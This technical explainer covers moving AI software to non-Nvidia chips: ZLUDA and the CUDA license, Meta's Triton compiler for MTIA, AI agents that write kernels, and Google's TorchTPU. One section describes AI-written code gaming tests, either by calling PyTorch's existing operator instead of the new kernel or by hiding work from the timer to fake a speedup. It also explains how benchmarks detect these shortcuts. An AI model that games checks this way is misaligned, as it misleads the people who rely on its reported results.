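Some tools translate CUDA programs after compilation, so the user doesn't need the source code. The best known is ZLUDA, an open-source project that replaces Nvidia's libraries and recompiles a program's PTX for another maker's GPU. AMD helped fund it, then asked its developer to take the code down, as Tom's Hardware reported in *AMD asks developer to take down open source ZLUDA*. An unnamed backer rescued the project, but its team is too small to keep up with everything Nvidia adds to CUDA. 3DTested's *A project to bring CUDA to non-Nvidia GPUs is making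 major progress* described two full-time developers who were concentrating on AI programs.

Nvidia also restricts this kind of translation by contract. The *EULA* (2025) for CUDA 13.0 forbids users to decompile or reverse engineer the output of its tools in order to translate it for "a non-NVIDIA platform." It also limits the toolkit to developing applications "for use in systems with NVIDIA GPUs." The translation ban had been in the online license since 2021, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Halts The Use of CUDA On Other Platforms*. It attracted attention when a software engineer noticed it in the license text included with CUDA 11.6 and later. Tom's Hardware thought the likely targets were ZLUDA and some Chinese GPU makers.

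The ban covers compiled output, such as PTX, but developers keep the rights to their own applications under the license. A team that converts its own CUDA source files to HIP therefore faces much less legal risk than one that decompiles Nvidia's libraries for another chip. It is unclear how a court would apply the clauses to a tool like ZLUDA.

The license matters little for Maia, because PTX would be a poor starting point anyway. A translator for Maia would have to work out the original blocks from instructions for single threads, and then plan all the copying. Triton source is a better starting point because it still has the blocks.

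### Meta's compiler for a chip without GPU threads

The best evidence on whether GPU kernels written in Triton can move to a chip like Maia comes from Meta. Its MTIA-2i inference accelerator has 64 processing elements in an eight-by-eight grid. Each contains two small processors, 384 KB of local memory, and separate units for matrix multiplication, vector operations, sums and copying. As on Maia, the processors queue commands and the other units carry them out. *Triton for MTIA* identifies three mismatches between this chip and the GPUs Triton was designed for.

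GPUs and Meta's MTIA chip execute programs differently. A GPU thread works on individual numbers, while the units in MTIA work on whole blocks of them. Triton's operations also apply to blocks, so Meta's compiler can assign an operation to a unit that supports it. If none does, the compiler turns the operation into slower but more flexible vector instructions for one of the chip's processors.

The second mismatch is on-chip memory. GPUs have caches, but an MTIA program has to copy data into circular buffers, which are queues that one unit adds data to while another removes it. Triton code doesn't define these buffers, so the compiler has to create them. It can calculate their size because Triton fixes the size of every block at compile time. For example, a kernel that uses three 32 KB blocks has room for four copies of each, so the chip can load the next blocks while it works on the current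 ones.

The last mismatch is scheduling, which a GPU does in hardware. On MTIA, the compiler has to arrange the commands so that copying and arithmetic overlap, and it divides the commands between the two processors so that neither holds up the other units. The hardware makes a unit wait if it tries to read data that has not arrived, but the compiler still has to determine when each buffer's contents are no longer needed, which is difficult in kernels with loops and branches.

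The compiler also decides which processing element runs each program instance. In a language model's attention, each token is compared with the tokens before it, so instances that handle later tokens take longer. Suppose the chip has two elements and must run eight instances, which take 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 8 units of time. If the first element gets the first four, it finishes after 10 units and the other after 26. If the compiler assigns them in a zigzag, with the 1, 4, 5 and 8-unit instances on one element and the rest on the other, both finish after 18. On a real workload, zigzag assignment made the kernel up to 80% faster.

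Meta tested coverage by collecting every distinct combination of operator, number format and matrix size in ten of its models and running them through PyTorch's compiler and Triton. 94.5% of the inference cases and 94.7% of the training cases passed. Hardware limits caused most of the failures. One missing operator can stop a model, so these percentages don't measure the share of models that would run.

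The kernels also performed well. Matrix multiplication kernels exceeded 80% of the hardware's limit. In one recommendation model, the kernels that PyTorch's compiler generated were 31% faster than the handwritten ones they replaced, because they combined several operators and were tailored to the exact matrix sizes. The whole model handled only 4% more queries per second, since these kernels did only a small part of its work.

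By mid-2025, Meta used Triton in about 60 types of model on MTIA. Triton accounted for half of these models' layers and 47% of their running time, excluding matrix multiplication. The number of model types had tripled within three months.

### Why five of sixteen kernels needed rewriting

In a separate exercise, Meta's engineers moved 16 Triton kernels from GPUs to MTIA. Eleven carried over directly and ran fast enough for the models that needed them.

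Some of the kernels, however, relied on behavior that Triton doesn't define. When a mask stops a kernel from reading past the end of a list, the programmer can specify a value for the extra positions, for example with `other=0.0`. If the programmer doesn't, some GPUs happen to fill the positions with zeros, while MTIA leaves whatever was in memory before.

This makes no difference to the earlier kernel that adds two lists, because the same mask keeps the extra positions out of the result. But if a kernel adds up all 1,024 numbers in a block and only 576 are real, the total includes the other 448. It is right if those are zeros but wrong if they are leftover data, and a test on a GPU would never reveal the mistake. Some kernels used the leftover values as addresses and tried to read memory outside their data. Specifying the missing value fixed the kernels on both kinds of chip. *Triton for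 MTIA* describes these repairs separately from the five rewrites, so some of the 11 "directly portable" kernels may have needed them.

The other five kernels needed more changes:

- Two used a remainder operation to wrap around the end of a matrix, which prevented the compiler from using DMA copies. Small changes to the address calculation solved this, and the new versions also ran on GPUs.
- One gave results outside the permitted error, because MTIA handles multiplications of mixed number formats differently. The engineers added an explicit conversion.
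- The remaining two were complex enough to need a different design for MTIA, for example one that keeps data on the chip and reuses it.

Only the last group required separate versions for different chips. For the others, programmers could have avoided the problem by writing the GPU kernel more carefully. Programmers will probably still need to make some adjustments. *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* describes Meta's version of Triton as a dedicated dialect, because the hardware requires some departures from the standard language.

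### What this implies for Maia and NPL

Maia differs from a GPU in the same three ways as MTIA, so Meta's results show that a Triton compiler for this kind of chip can work in production, though not that Microsoft's does. The 16 kernels were ones that Meta's own models needed, and many of those models recommend content rather than generate text. Maia's compiler also has to do more in one respect, because MTIA's hardware tracks whether a buffer contains new data, while a Maia program has to use semaphores to specify what each instruction waits for.

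Microsoft has published a Maia 200 speed for only one whole model, Qwen 2.5 7B, which is small, isn't a mixture-of-experts model and ran on a single chip. V4-Pro would be a much more demanding test. The Triton compiler could help with V4's many small operators, but Microsoft's engineers would probably have to write code specifically for Maia to handle the sparse attention and replace MegaMoE.

Meta's experience is less encouraging for NPL, Microsoft's low-level language. Meta first developed KNYFE, a language that gave programmers direct control of MTIA's buffers and copying. Its kernels matched expert C++ code, but the unfamiliar syntax put off all but the most experienced programmers. Meta abandoned it for Triton, which had the added advantage of being portable.

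KNYFE's failure suggests that few outsiders will choose NPL, but it doesn't mean Microsoft was wrong to develop it. NPL is based on C++, which many kernel writers already know, and it doesn't need many users if a small team at Microsoft can tune the most important kernels. Meta itself still sees a use for low-level programming, and has since built another such language that shares parts of its Triton compiler.

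### What ports cost, and one that failed

No company appears to have published a full count of the engineer-months it took to port a large language model. Shan and colleagues write that tuning V4 inference took "thousands of engineering hours", including work on Nvidia's chips. According to *Kaizen* (2026), manually porting a large scientific program written in CUDA can take months of developer effort. AI agents are reducing this time, and Meta already uses them to repair code after it is translated to HIP.

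As a rough example, suppose a port takes 5,000 hours of work at $200 an hour, or $1 million in total. A company that saves $5,000 per accelerator would recover that with 200 chips. But this assumes that the chip already has a working compiler, libraries and serving engine, which cost far more to develop. *Triton for MTIA* alone has 43 authors. The company also has to repeat part of the work for each new model design.

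Some ports fail outright. DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips. It could not complete a successful training run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, according to August 2025 reports summarized by Tom's Hardware. The reports attributed the failure to unstable performance, slow connections between chips, and gaps in CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's GPUs for training.

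V4 went much better on Ascend, but this was for inference, which needs fewer kernels and less coordination between chips than training. Within hours of the model's release, Huawei said its whole line of Ascend SuperNode systems was "fully adapted" to it, the South China Morning Post reported. DeepSeek served part of its own traffic on those systems from the first day. It had designed V4 partly with Ascend in mind and tested its communication method on Ascend before the release. AMD's engineers, by contrast, did much of their work in public after the model came out. A chip maker with early access to a model can finish the slowest stages of a port before customers start comparing speeds.

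## Can AI write the code that a new chip needs?

AI agents can already write most of the kernels that a new chip needs to run PyTorch, if they have a working compiler and thorough tests. They have more trouble making kernels fast, or changing a real serving engine without degrading the models it runs. Engineers spent thousands of hours tuning DeepSeek-V4 for inference. If agents can do such work cheaply, every company that competes with Nvidia benefits.

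### How the loop works

An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a compiler, and act on the results. *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* describes TritorX, an agent that Meta's engineers presented in December 2025 to write Triton kernels for their MTIA accelerator. It handles each PyTorch operator in the same way:

1. The model reads the operator's documentation and three example kernels, then writes a Triton kernel and a Python function that launches it.
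2. A checking program, called a linter, looks for forbidden commands and for parts of Triton that MTIA doesn't support.
3. Meta's own Triton compiler turns the kernel into code for the chip.
4. The chip runs the kernel on test inputs, and TritorX compares each result with that of PyTorch's existing CPU version.
5. If a step fails, the model receives the error message and writes a new version. After a crash it also gets information from a debugger, and after a wrong answer it gets a summary of both results.

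Meta wanted correct kernels and did not try to make them fast. An agent that also aims for speed measures how fast each correct kernel runs, reads the profiler's output and revises the code again. Some agents keep many candidates and develop the best ones. The survey *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (2026) describes this as a way to escape designs that small changes can't improve.

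TritorX used two open models from 2025, Meta's Code World Model (CWM) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. Each operator got up to three attempts, with up to 15 model calls per attempt. With 200 MTIA chips, 95% of a run finished within two hours. A single run produced correct kernels for 55% of the 568 operators with CWM and 72% with GPT-OSS. Meta combined many runs to get correct kernels for 481 operators, or 84.7%. Operators that only rearrange data were the easiest, with a 96% success rate, compared with 64% to 71% for those specific to neural networks.

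### How a wrong kernel can pass its tests

These percentages mean little if the tests are weak. A softmax kernel, for example, should subtract each row's largest number before taking exponentials. A kernel that skips this step still gives the right answer for inputs between −1 and 1, which a simple test might use. But the exponential of 100 is about 2.7 × 10⁴³, too large for single precision, so one input of 100 turns the result into an error value.

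To measure how often its tests missed such problems, Meta took kernels that had passed all of PyTorch's tests and ran them on inputs recorded from four models in training. Between 80% and 84% passed. After TritorX revised the failing kernels using the recorded inputs, 87% to 100% passed, depending on the model. PyTorch's tests are unusually thorough, with hundreds of cases for some operators, so a company with a weaker test suite should expect more hidden errors.

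Some generated code passes the tests without computing the result itself. The Python function that should launch the new kernel can instead call PyTorch's existing operator, which gives the right answer. *KernelGenBench*, the benchmark of AI-written kernels, detects this by replacing the Triton kernel with one that does nothing and running the code again. If the answer stays the same, the original kernel didn't contribute to it. This and other checks caught 43 shortcuts in code that models wrote without feedback.

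Code can also appear to run faster than it does. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a function that puts the real work in a separate queue on the GPU. The timer measures only the main queue, so it stops almost immediately, and the correct answer arrives later.

Errors too small for any single test to catch can add up. Huang and colleagues describe a generated kernel for a mixture-of-experts model that splits a long sum into parts and adds them in whatever order the GPU finishes them. It also rounds the results differently from the original. The kernel passed every unit test, but over dozens of layers and thousands of generated tokens, the differences lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The only reliable check is to run the whole model, which takes much longer than testing one kernel.

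### Results beyond Nvidia's chips

KernelGenBench tests whether agents that do well on Nvidia's chips also do well on others. It uses the same 110 PyTorch operators on six platforms: Nvidia, the Chinese makers Moore Threads, Hygon and Iluvatar CoreX, and two unnamed companies. All kernels are in Triton, and each agent has 30 minutes per operator. The table compares Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.6) with the specialized kernel agent AutoKernel (running GLM-5.0). Speeds are relative to the existing PyTorch kernels on the same platform.

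| Platform | Claude Code: correct | Claude Code: speed | AutoKernel: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 92% | 0.86× | 87% |
| Moore Threads | 93% | 0.80× | 56% |
| Hygon | 88% | 0.87× | 64% |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 83% | 0.83× | 25% |
| Platform A | 89% | 0.18× | 53% |
| Platform B | 96% | 0.89× | 59% |

Claude Code wrote correct kernels on almost every platform, but on Platform A they ran at less than a fifth of the speed of the existing ones. AutoKernel did far worse on non-Nvidia chips. Problems with the chips' own software were partly responsible. On Iluvatar CoreX, missing or incompatible features affected at least 10 of the 110 operators, and the compiler sometimes crashed or hung. An agent can learn little from a compiler that hangs. Moore Threads' compiler repeatedly rejected code that mixed 32-bit and 64-bit integers, though an agent can work around a strict compiler if the error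 messages are clear.

Claude Code also used 1.27 to 2.06 times as many tokens on other platforms as on Nvidia, and took up to twice as long. The extra tokens cost little. The whole study used over 15 billion tokens and cost about $20,000, or roughly $1.33 per million. Claude Code used 173 million tokens on Platform A, which would cost about $1,150 even at five times that average price. That is less than the cost of six hours of an engineer's time at $200 an hour.

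The kernels that matter most for inference were harder. On Nvidia, Claude Code got 68% of the benchmark's 50 vLLM operators right. For 13 of the 50, neither Claude Code nor OpenCode, a rival agent, succeeded with either Opus 4.6 or GLM-5.0. The hard ones included attention kernels that read the KV cache, matrix multiplication with narrow number formats, and parts of mixture-of-experts layers. A company building an inference chip would need all of these.

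### How fast the kernels are

Agents produce the largest speedups where people have done the least tuning. In *KForge*, Sereda, Bartan and colleagues (2026) used two agents, both running Claude Opus 4.6. One wrote kernels, and the other read profiler data and recommended changes. Their system can generate code for Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Intel chips, but they published results only for Nvidia's B200 and Intel's Arc B580.

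On the B200, they replaced three kernels in TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's serving engine, while it ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. One of the kernels ran up to 1.43 times as fast as before, but the whole model produced only 2.12% more tokens per second, because other kernels take up most of the running time. On the Arc B580, they generated Triton kernels for 37 small test programs, each a matrix multiplication followed by a few simpler steps. On average, these ran 5.13 times as fast as the better of PyTorch's two modes. Part of the gain came from doing the multiplications in 16 bits rather than from better code.

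The two figures suggest that agents help Nvidia's rivals more than they help Nvidia. But each figure compares new kernels with old ones on the same chip, and the workloads differ, so the figures don't show how close Intel's card came to Nvidia's performance.

KernelGenBench also tested whether agents could reproduce 50 routines from cuBLAS, which is some of Nvidia's most heavily tuned code. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, got 94% of them right, but its versions ran at about half the speed of Nvidia's.

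Newer models can compete with a mature compiler. In *AI as a Compiler* (September 2026), Costa, Castes and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to translate Triton kernels directly into PTX, skipping all of Triton's intermediate steps. They tested twelve common kernels on three generations of Nvidia GPUs and, on the B200, ten more from recent research papers. The translated kernels ran at 0.83 to 3.34 times the speed of the Triton-compiled versions, which the team had tuned for each GPU.

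For simple operators such as ReLU, the two methods were within about 1% of each other. The largest gain was for BitDelta, a method that stores the changes from fine-tuning a model as single bits. The generated code unpacks those bits directly into the form that the Tensor Cores need, which Triton's compiler doesn't do. The slowest result, 0.83, was for 16-bit matrix multiplication on the H100. Simple kernels usually cost less than $1.50 in model fees, while matrix multiplications and convolutions cost roughly $5 to $12.

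Costa and colleagues published the best speeds they found, but speeds varied between runs. FlashAttention reached 1.37 times Triton's speed in the best of five runs but averaged 1.24. The researchers also used Triton as the baseline rather than the fastest handwritten CUDA, so their results don't show that GPT-6 Astra can beat a kernel like FlashAttention-4.

The choice of model made a large difference. On one 16-bit matrix multiplication, GPT-5.4's kernel reached 73% of Triton's speed, those from GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra reached 87%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reached 97%. GPT-6 Astra was the first to match Triton. A smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, never produced an acceptable kernel.

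Costa and colleagues also tried to replace tests with proof, using a program called Volta that can prove a PTX kernel does the same calculation as the Triton original. When they required such a proof for every kernel, matrix multiplication on the B200 fell from 103% of Triton's speed to 24%, because Volta didn't support the newest Tensor Core instructions. After extending Volta, they could verify all but two of the common kernels and six of the ten from research papers. But Volta treats numbers as exact, so it would not catch rounding errors like those in Huang and colleagues' example.

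These studies also show agents improving code for Nvidia's own chips, and Nvidia's users can easily adopt the results. In *FlashInfer-Bench*, Xing, Zhai and colleagues (2026) built a system that tests AI-written kernels on recorded requests and swaps the fastest correct one into vLLM or SGLang. Users can turn the system on with a setting, without changing any code.

### Changes to real AI software

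Most of these studies test kernels in isolation. Huang and colleagues instead collected 31 changes to Triton kernels that developers had already made in PyTorch, vLLM and SGLang, and asked AI models to make the same changes. To succeed, an AI-written change had to match the human version on unit tests, preserve the accuracy of the language model that used the kernel, and slow that model's responses by no more than about 2%.

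The models tested were DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without reasoning, Qwen3.5-397B, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, all with the same simple coding agent. On average, they succeeded in 19% of cases. The best, Qwen3.5, completed 8 of the 31 tasks. The models wrote kernels that passed all unit tests in 43% of cases, but more than half of those kernels then failed on accuracy or speed.

The success rate was 31% for fixing or extending an existing kernel, 23% for speeding one up, and only 5% for writing one where no Triton version existed. Porting usually resembles fixing or extending a kernel, because an engineer moving a model to another chip often has a GPU kernel to start from. Many failures were basic Triton mistakes. One model, for example, used `tl.min`, which finds the smallest number in a block, instead of `tl.minimum`, which picks the smaller of two values.

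The newest models in this test date from March 2026, and nobody appears to have published results for later ones. In Costa and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5.4 was the weakest of the OpenAI models that produced a working kernel. Current models would probably do much better than 19%, but that comparison can't show how much better, because its kernels did not have to fit into a large program.

### Kernels for TPUs, Trainium and a little-known chip

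Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium are closer to Maia than Intel's GPUs are, because their kernels also have to manage on-chip memory and copying explicitly. Agents do well on both TPUs and Trainium, but only when they get feedback.

In *MaxKernel* (2026), Wang, Cai and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 10 of 50 TPU kernel tasks without feedback, even with 100 tries at each. With a loop of compiling, testing and profiling, it typically solved 48, and five loops in parallel solved all 50. The resulting kernels averaged 1.62 times the speed of code from XLA, Google's standard compiler. Only 34 of the 50 were faster than XLA's, and the average slightly overstates the speedup because it counts slower kernels as equally fast.

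Google's agent also did well against people on eight production kernels that had human-written versions. Its versions ran 2.32 times as fast as the unoptimized code, compared with 2.02 times for the human ones. Wang and colleagues gave the agent manuals for programming TPUs but no hand-tuned kernels to copy. To prevent cheating, they fixed the tests before the agent began writing kernels.

The effect of feedback was even larger on Trainium. *NKI-Agent* (Tang, Huan and colleagues, 2026) found no public training data for NKI, Amazon's kernel language. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 6% of the paper's tasks when it had one try and no tools, and 77.3% of 150 tasks when it could compile and test its code. *AccelOpt* (2025) aimed to tune Trainium kernels without recipes from human experts by having agents record what they learned from earlier attempts. For *Exploiting Native Hardware Heterogeneity* (2026),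 researchers optimized a Trainium kernel with an agent loop from Amazon's AWS Labs, but still added constraints based on human expertise.

Agents can even make up for poor documentation. In *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop*, Chun (2026) used them to optimize kernels for RNGD, a FuriosaAI accelerator whose programming language is new and sparsely documented. The agents first wrote and checked their own summary of the manual. They then measured the chip with small experiments and recorded which constructs the compiler accepted. In 12 days, they tuned three kernels that the open model Gemma-4-12B uses to generate tokens. The kernels averaged 9.3 times the speed of the official versions, and each took at most 25% longer than the minimum time needed to read its weights.

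### What agents would need for Maia

There is a good case that agents give CUDA an advantage. Models learn from public code, and Sereda and colleagues note that far more of it is for CUDA than for newer platforms. Chun writes that models' accuracy "collapses" on chips they have rarely seen. *KernelEvolve* (2025), which describes another of Meta's kernel-writing systems, says that information about MTIA is largely missing from public training data, so Meta's engineers had to supply it. Maia has the same problem, because Microsoft has published no manual and announced no way for outsiders to rent a chip.

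However, Meta's engineers found that TritorX worked best with simple prompts that included no MTIA manual, and that the model learned the chip's rules from error messages. For example, MTIA can only read memory at addresses that are multiples of 32 bytes, and the compiler reports an error when a kernel breaks this rule. The model could already write Triton, so it only had to learn where MTIA differed. KernelEvolve's agents also had to use data structures that exist only on MTIA, so they needed more help.

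TritorX can also write kernels for a chip that doesn't physically exist yet. In one run with GPT-OSS, it used only a simulator to write kernels for a future version of MTIA and covered 73.1% of the operators, compared with 72.0% in a single run on real chips. Meta passed the errors it found to its compiler and chip engineers, who could fix problems before the chip went into production. Maia's toolkit includes a compiler and a simulator, and PyTorch's tests are public, so developers in the preview might be able to repeat Meta's experiment. Tuning the kernels for speed would be harder, because that depends on how accurately the simulator predicts timing.

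Costa and colleagues go further and suggest using a model in place of a compiler for new chips, which could be much cheaper than building a compiler. But they tested this only on Nvidia's GPUs, where the model could look up PTX instructions in a public manual. For Maia, Microsoft would have to give the model its internal documentation for NPL and the chip's instructions.

Microsoft's own engineers are therefore best placed to benefit, because they have the documentation, the chips and the production models to test with. One obvious target is memory-limited matrix multiplication, where their published kernels reached only about half of Maia's peak bandwidth. But agents would help Google, Amazon and AMD too, so Microsoft could narrow Nvidia's lead without gaining on its other rivals.

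No one appears to have reported AI-written kernels for Maia. Xu and colleagues don't mention any in their August paper, but they don't cover the software stack either. Microsoft may well use agents internally to write kernels.

If AI writes Maia's code, that code will need tests designed for the chip's particular weaknesses. For example, a kernel with a missing semaphore condition gives wrong answers only when a copy arrives late. Because the chip's timing hardly varies, such a kernel could pass thousands of identical tests and then fail in production, when traffic from other chips delays the data. Microsoft's tools for Maia 100 included a check for this kind of error, and an AI agent would need to run it on every kernel it writes.

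## How does Google's software for its TPU chips compare?

Google's software for its tensor processing units (TPUs) is more mature than Microsoft's Maia toolkit and much more available to outsiders, who can rent the chips, read the manuals and download most of the tools. But Google built the software mainly around its own framework, JAX, and for years PyTorch worked poorly on TPUs. In October 2026, Google released TorchTPU, a backend meant to fix this.

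### JAX, XLA and Pallas

JAX is a Python framework for numerical computing. A JAX user writes a layer of a model as an ordinary function, such as one that returns `jnp.maximum(a @ b, 0)`, which multiplies two matrices and replaces negative results with zero. When the user applies `jax.jit` to the function, JAX runs it once with placeholders that have a shape and a number format but no values. It records the operations in StableHLO, a standard format with about 110 operations.

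XLA, Google's compiler, turns that record into a program for the TPU. It receives a whole step of the model at once, so it can merge operations, choose a layout for each matrix and plan the copying into on-chip memory across many layers. If the model runs on several chips, the user states how to divide the matrices and XLA adds the collectives. It can start a transfer early and schedule other arithmetic while the data travels. *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026) gives this overlap as a main reason for keeping XLA.

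PyTorch's compiler has less freedom on an Nvidia GPU because it can't rearrange the code inside the cuBLAS and NCCL routines it usually calls.

Like Maia, a TPU has scratchpad memory and separate units for different jobs. TensorCores do dense arithmetic, while SparseCores handle irregular memory access and some communication. Programmers who want direct control write kernels in Pallas, an extension of JAX. The core of a Pallas kernel that adds two lists can be very short:

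```python
def add(a_ref, b_ref, c_ref):
    c_ref[...] = a_ref[...] + b_ref[...]
```

Each name refers to a block of data in on-chip memory. The programmer separately specifies the block size and which block each step needs. Pallas can then fetch the next block while the chip adds the current one. A Triton compiler for a chip like Maia often has to work out these blocks from a list of addresses.

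The programmer still has to leave room in memory for the next block. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, by Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) of SemiAnalysis, describes an attention kernel that fetched and processed about 16,000 tokens at a time, which left almost no memory for fetching ahead. Engineers kept the large fetches but processed 4,000 tokens at a time. A small model's output rose from 64,900 to 96,300 tokens per second.

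### What whole-model compilation makes easy and hard

A researcher who designs a new kind of attention can write it in standard JAX operations and run it on a TPU without a custom kernel. Engineers did this for Qwen3.5, an open mixture-of-experts model. Some of its layers use Gated DeltaNet, which replaces the growing KV cache with a fixed-size table that the model updates at every token. Plain PyTorch can also run such a layer on a GPU, so XLA's advantage is mainly that it can optimize the layer together with the operations around it.

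The engineers then needed Pallas to make the layer fast. One improvement came from rearranging the formula for the layer's output, (*S* + Δ*k*ᵀ)*q*, where *S* is the old table after some decay, *k* is the new token's key, *q* is its query and Δ is a correction. In the first version, the matrix unit waited for the vector unit to update the table. But the output also equals *Sq* + Δ(*k*ᵀ*q*), so the matrix unit can calculate *Sq* while the vector unit prepares the table for the next token.

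This raised the whole model's throughput by 2.8% to 4.5%. Compilers usually avoid regrouping sums in this way because it can change the rounding. A later version merged the layer with the convolution before it, and the merged kernel ran 1.4 to 2.1 times as fast as its predecessor.

Changing input shapes cause more trouble because XLA normally compiles a program for fixed sizes, so a prompt of 1,100 tokens needs a different program from one of 1,101. Triton's addition kernel takes the list's length as an ordinary argument, so one compiled version can handle many lengths. Serving engines on TPUs avoid constant recompilation by rounding input lengths up to a few standard sizes. If the available sizes are 1,024 and 2,048, a prompt of 1,100 tokens takes up 2,048 places and wastes 46% of them.

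Choosing sizes better can recover some of this loss. For Qwen3.5, engineers matched the size of some internal tables to the number of active requests instead of the maximum. With 64 requests at once, output per chip rose from 2,328 to 2,516 tokens per second. Basile and colleagues wrote in April that Google was also working on "bounded dynamism," which lets one program handle any size up to a limit.

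Some operators don't have a predictable output size. PyTorch's `torch.nonzero`, for example, returns the positions of a matrix's nonzero entries, and XLA cannot determine in advance how many there will be. *TorchTPU* (van Greunen, Basile and Ko, 2026), a set of slides for a PyTorch conference, lists the use of such operators among the habits that model designers have picked up from GPUs.

Attention heads of width 64 are another such habit. The matrix unit in Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU, is a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers. According to Ibarra and colleagues, an attention head with 128 columns can use at most half of it, and one with 64 at most a quarter. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss has heads of width 64. On an Nvidia GPU, heads this narrow lose almost no performance, because the matrix units work on smaller pieces. Basile and colleagues recommend widths of 128 or 256, but changing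 the width requires retraining the model. People serving someone else's model don't have that option, so they need kernels that pack the data more efficiently.

How much work it takes to move a model to TPUs therefore depends heavily on the model's dimensions. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that a model with suitable dimensions takes weeks of tuning, while one with awkward dimensions needs new kernels just to match Nvidia's performance.

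### Why PyTorch users found TPUs awkward

By default, PyTorch runs operators one at a time, which is called eager mode. PyTorch/XLA, the backend that Google introduced in 2020, instead recorded operators without running them immediately. When the program needed a result or called `mark_step()`, XLA compiled everything recorded so far and ran it. Developers could keep their models in PyTorch and still benefit from XLA, but even printing a number in the middle of a calculation could split the recording and trigger another compilation.

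Simpson (2026), in *Introducing TorchTPU*, says the main faults of PyTorch/XLA are intrusive code changes, very long compile times, the lack of a true eager mode, and slow support for PyTorch's newer ways of splitting work across chips. PyTorch/XLA also required every process in a training job to run the same program. Ordinary PyTorch scripts often don't do this, for example because only the first process writes the logs.

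Users had similar complaints. In a Hacker News discussion of TorchTPU in April 2026, one researcher described PyTorch/XLA as full of bugs and undocumented behavior, including training runs that hung after eight hours without an error message. Gornshtein's *TPU v6e Performance Deep Dive* describes training a mixture-of-experts model with four billion weights on eight chips of the generation before Ironwood. The first run reached 0.5% of the chips' peak speed, and after a week of work another reached 8.6%, or roughly 79 of each chip's 918 Tflop/s.

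Lee Howes, one of the engineering leads for Google's TorchTPU, told The Stack that getting access to TPUs through PyTorch "has always been difficult."

### TorchTPU

Google began work on TorchTPU in mid-2025 with Meta's PyTorch team. It presented the design in April 2026 and open-sourced the code on October 20, as EconoTimes' *Google Open-Sources TorchTPU to Expand PyTorch Access to Its AI Chips* (2026) reported. According to the PyTorch documentation in May, TorchTPU would replace PyTorch/XLA once it was public.

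Developers can install version 0.2.0 with Python's usual package manager, and the release includes examples for models such as Llama and Qwen, according to Human Coders News' *Google open-source TorchTPU, un back end PyTorch natif pour les TPU* (2026). As in Microsoft's slide for Maia 100, a programmer starts by changing the device name, here from `"cuda"` to `"tpu"`. Simpson says the model should then run, but not at the chip's full speed.

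TorchTPU offers three eager modes. Debug mode runs one operator at a time and waits for it to finish, so that errors appear where they occur. Strict mode also sends single operators but lets the CPU carry on, as PyTorch does on a GPU. Fused mode holds operators back briefly and compiles several together. Users can also compile the whole model with `torch.compile`, which sends it to XLA instead of generating Triton kernels. Van Greunen and colleagues published these times for one TPU, before the public release:

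| Task | Debug | Strict | Fused | Compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M, one training step | 2.9 s | 0.64 s | 0.29 s | 0.047 s |
| Llama 3.2 1B, one training step | 3.4 s | 2.0 s | 1.4 s | 0.85 s |
| Llama 3.2 1B, one forward pass | 0.31 s | 0.19 s | 0.10 s | 0.067 s |

Compiling made the small Gemma model almost 14 times as fast as it was in strict mode, but it made training the larger Llama model only 2.4 times as fast. The small model probably spent most of its time starting operators rather than calculating. TPUs still depend on compilation for speed, though developers can now find mistakes in eager mode before compiling.

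TorchTPU also lets processes run slightly different programs. This is risky when operators are held back to run together. If the first process adds an extra calculation for its logs, and that calculation is compiled into the same program as a collective, the chips may wait for each other forever. TorchTPU therefore puts each collective in its own small program, which is safer but gives XLA fewer chances to overlap communication with arithmetic. Van Greunen and colleagues still measured nearly linear scaling for Llama 3.2 1B. Training speed rose from 0.68 batches per second on 8 TPUs to 21.54 on 256, almost 32 times as fast.

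Coverage improved quickly during the year. In an early test, the developers tried 4,315 models from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and 68.8% ran on both a CPU and a TPU. Only 289 failed because of unsupported operators, and just 14 operators were missing. Another 19 failed because of bugs, and most of the other failures came from test scripts, the system or the models. Simpson reports that by October TorchTPU supported about 450 PyTorch operators and the team had validated it on the 5,000 most downloaded models. The 450 figure is not directly comparable with the 568 operators that Meta attempted for MTIA, because Google leaves out operators that PyTorch builds from others.

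A model with its own CUDA or Triton kernels takes more work to move to TPUs. TorchTPU accepts kernels written in Pallas or in Helion, a newer language from the PyTorch project. Helion produces Triton code for GPUs and Pallas code for TPUs, so programmers can write a kernel once for both. Helion kernels could in principle run on Maia too, through Microsoft's Triton compiler, though Microsoft does not appear to have announced this.

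Most reported results so far come from Google. The Chinese technology site 智东西's *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026) reports that Google says it tested training on up to 8,000 Ironwood chips, and that training Qwen3-8B reached up to 52% of peak speed. Google also says the Indian company Zenteiq.ai more than quadrupled its inference throughput, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing what Zenteiq.ai used before. Few independent users appear to have published measurements in the six weeks since the release.

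### Serving models with vLLM and SGLang

Google has changed the way vLLM runs on TPUs twice. The first version used PyTorch/XLA. The second, which vLLM introduced as a single backend for PyTorch and JAX, uses a JAX version of a model if one exists. Otherwise, a layer called TorchAX intercepts each PyTorch operator and translates it into JAX operations. This let Google reuse its mature JAX kernels, but the translation caused many problems, according to Ibarra and colleagues. SGLang instead built a separate engine in JAX. Google and its partners are now moving both engines to TorchTPU, which lets the TPU versions share more code with the GPU versions.

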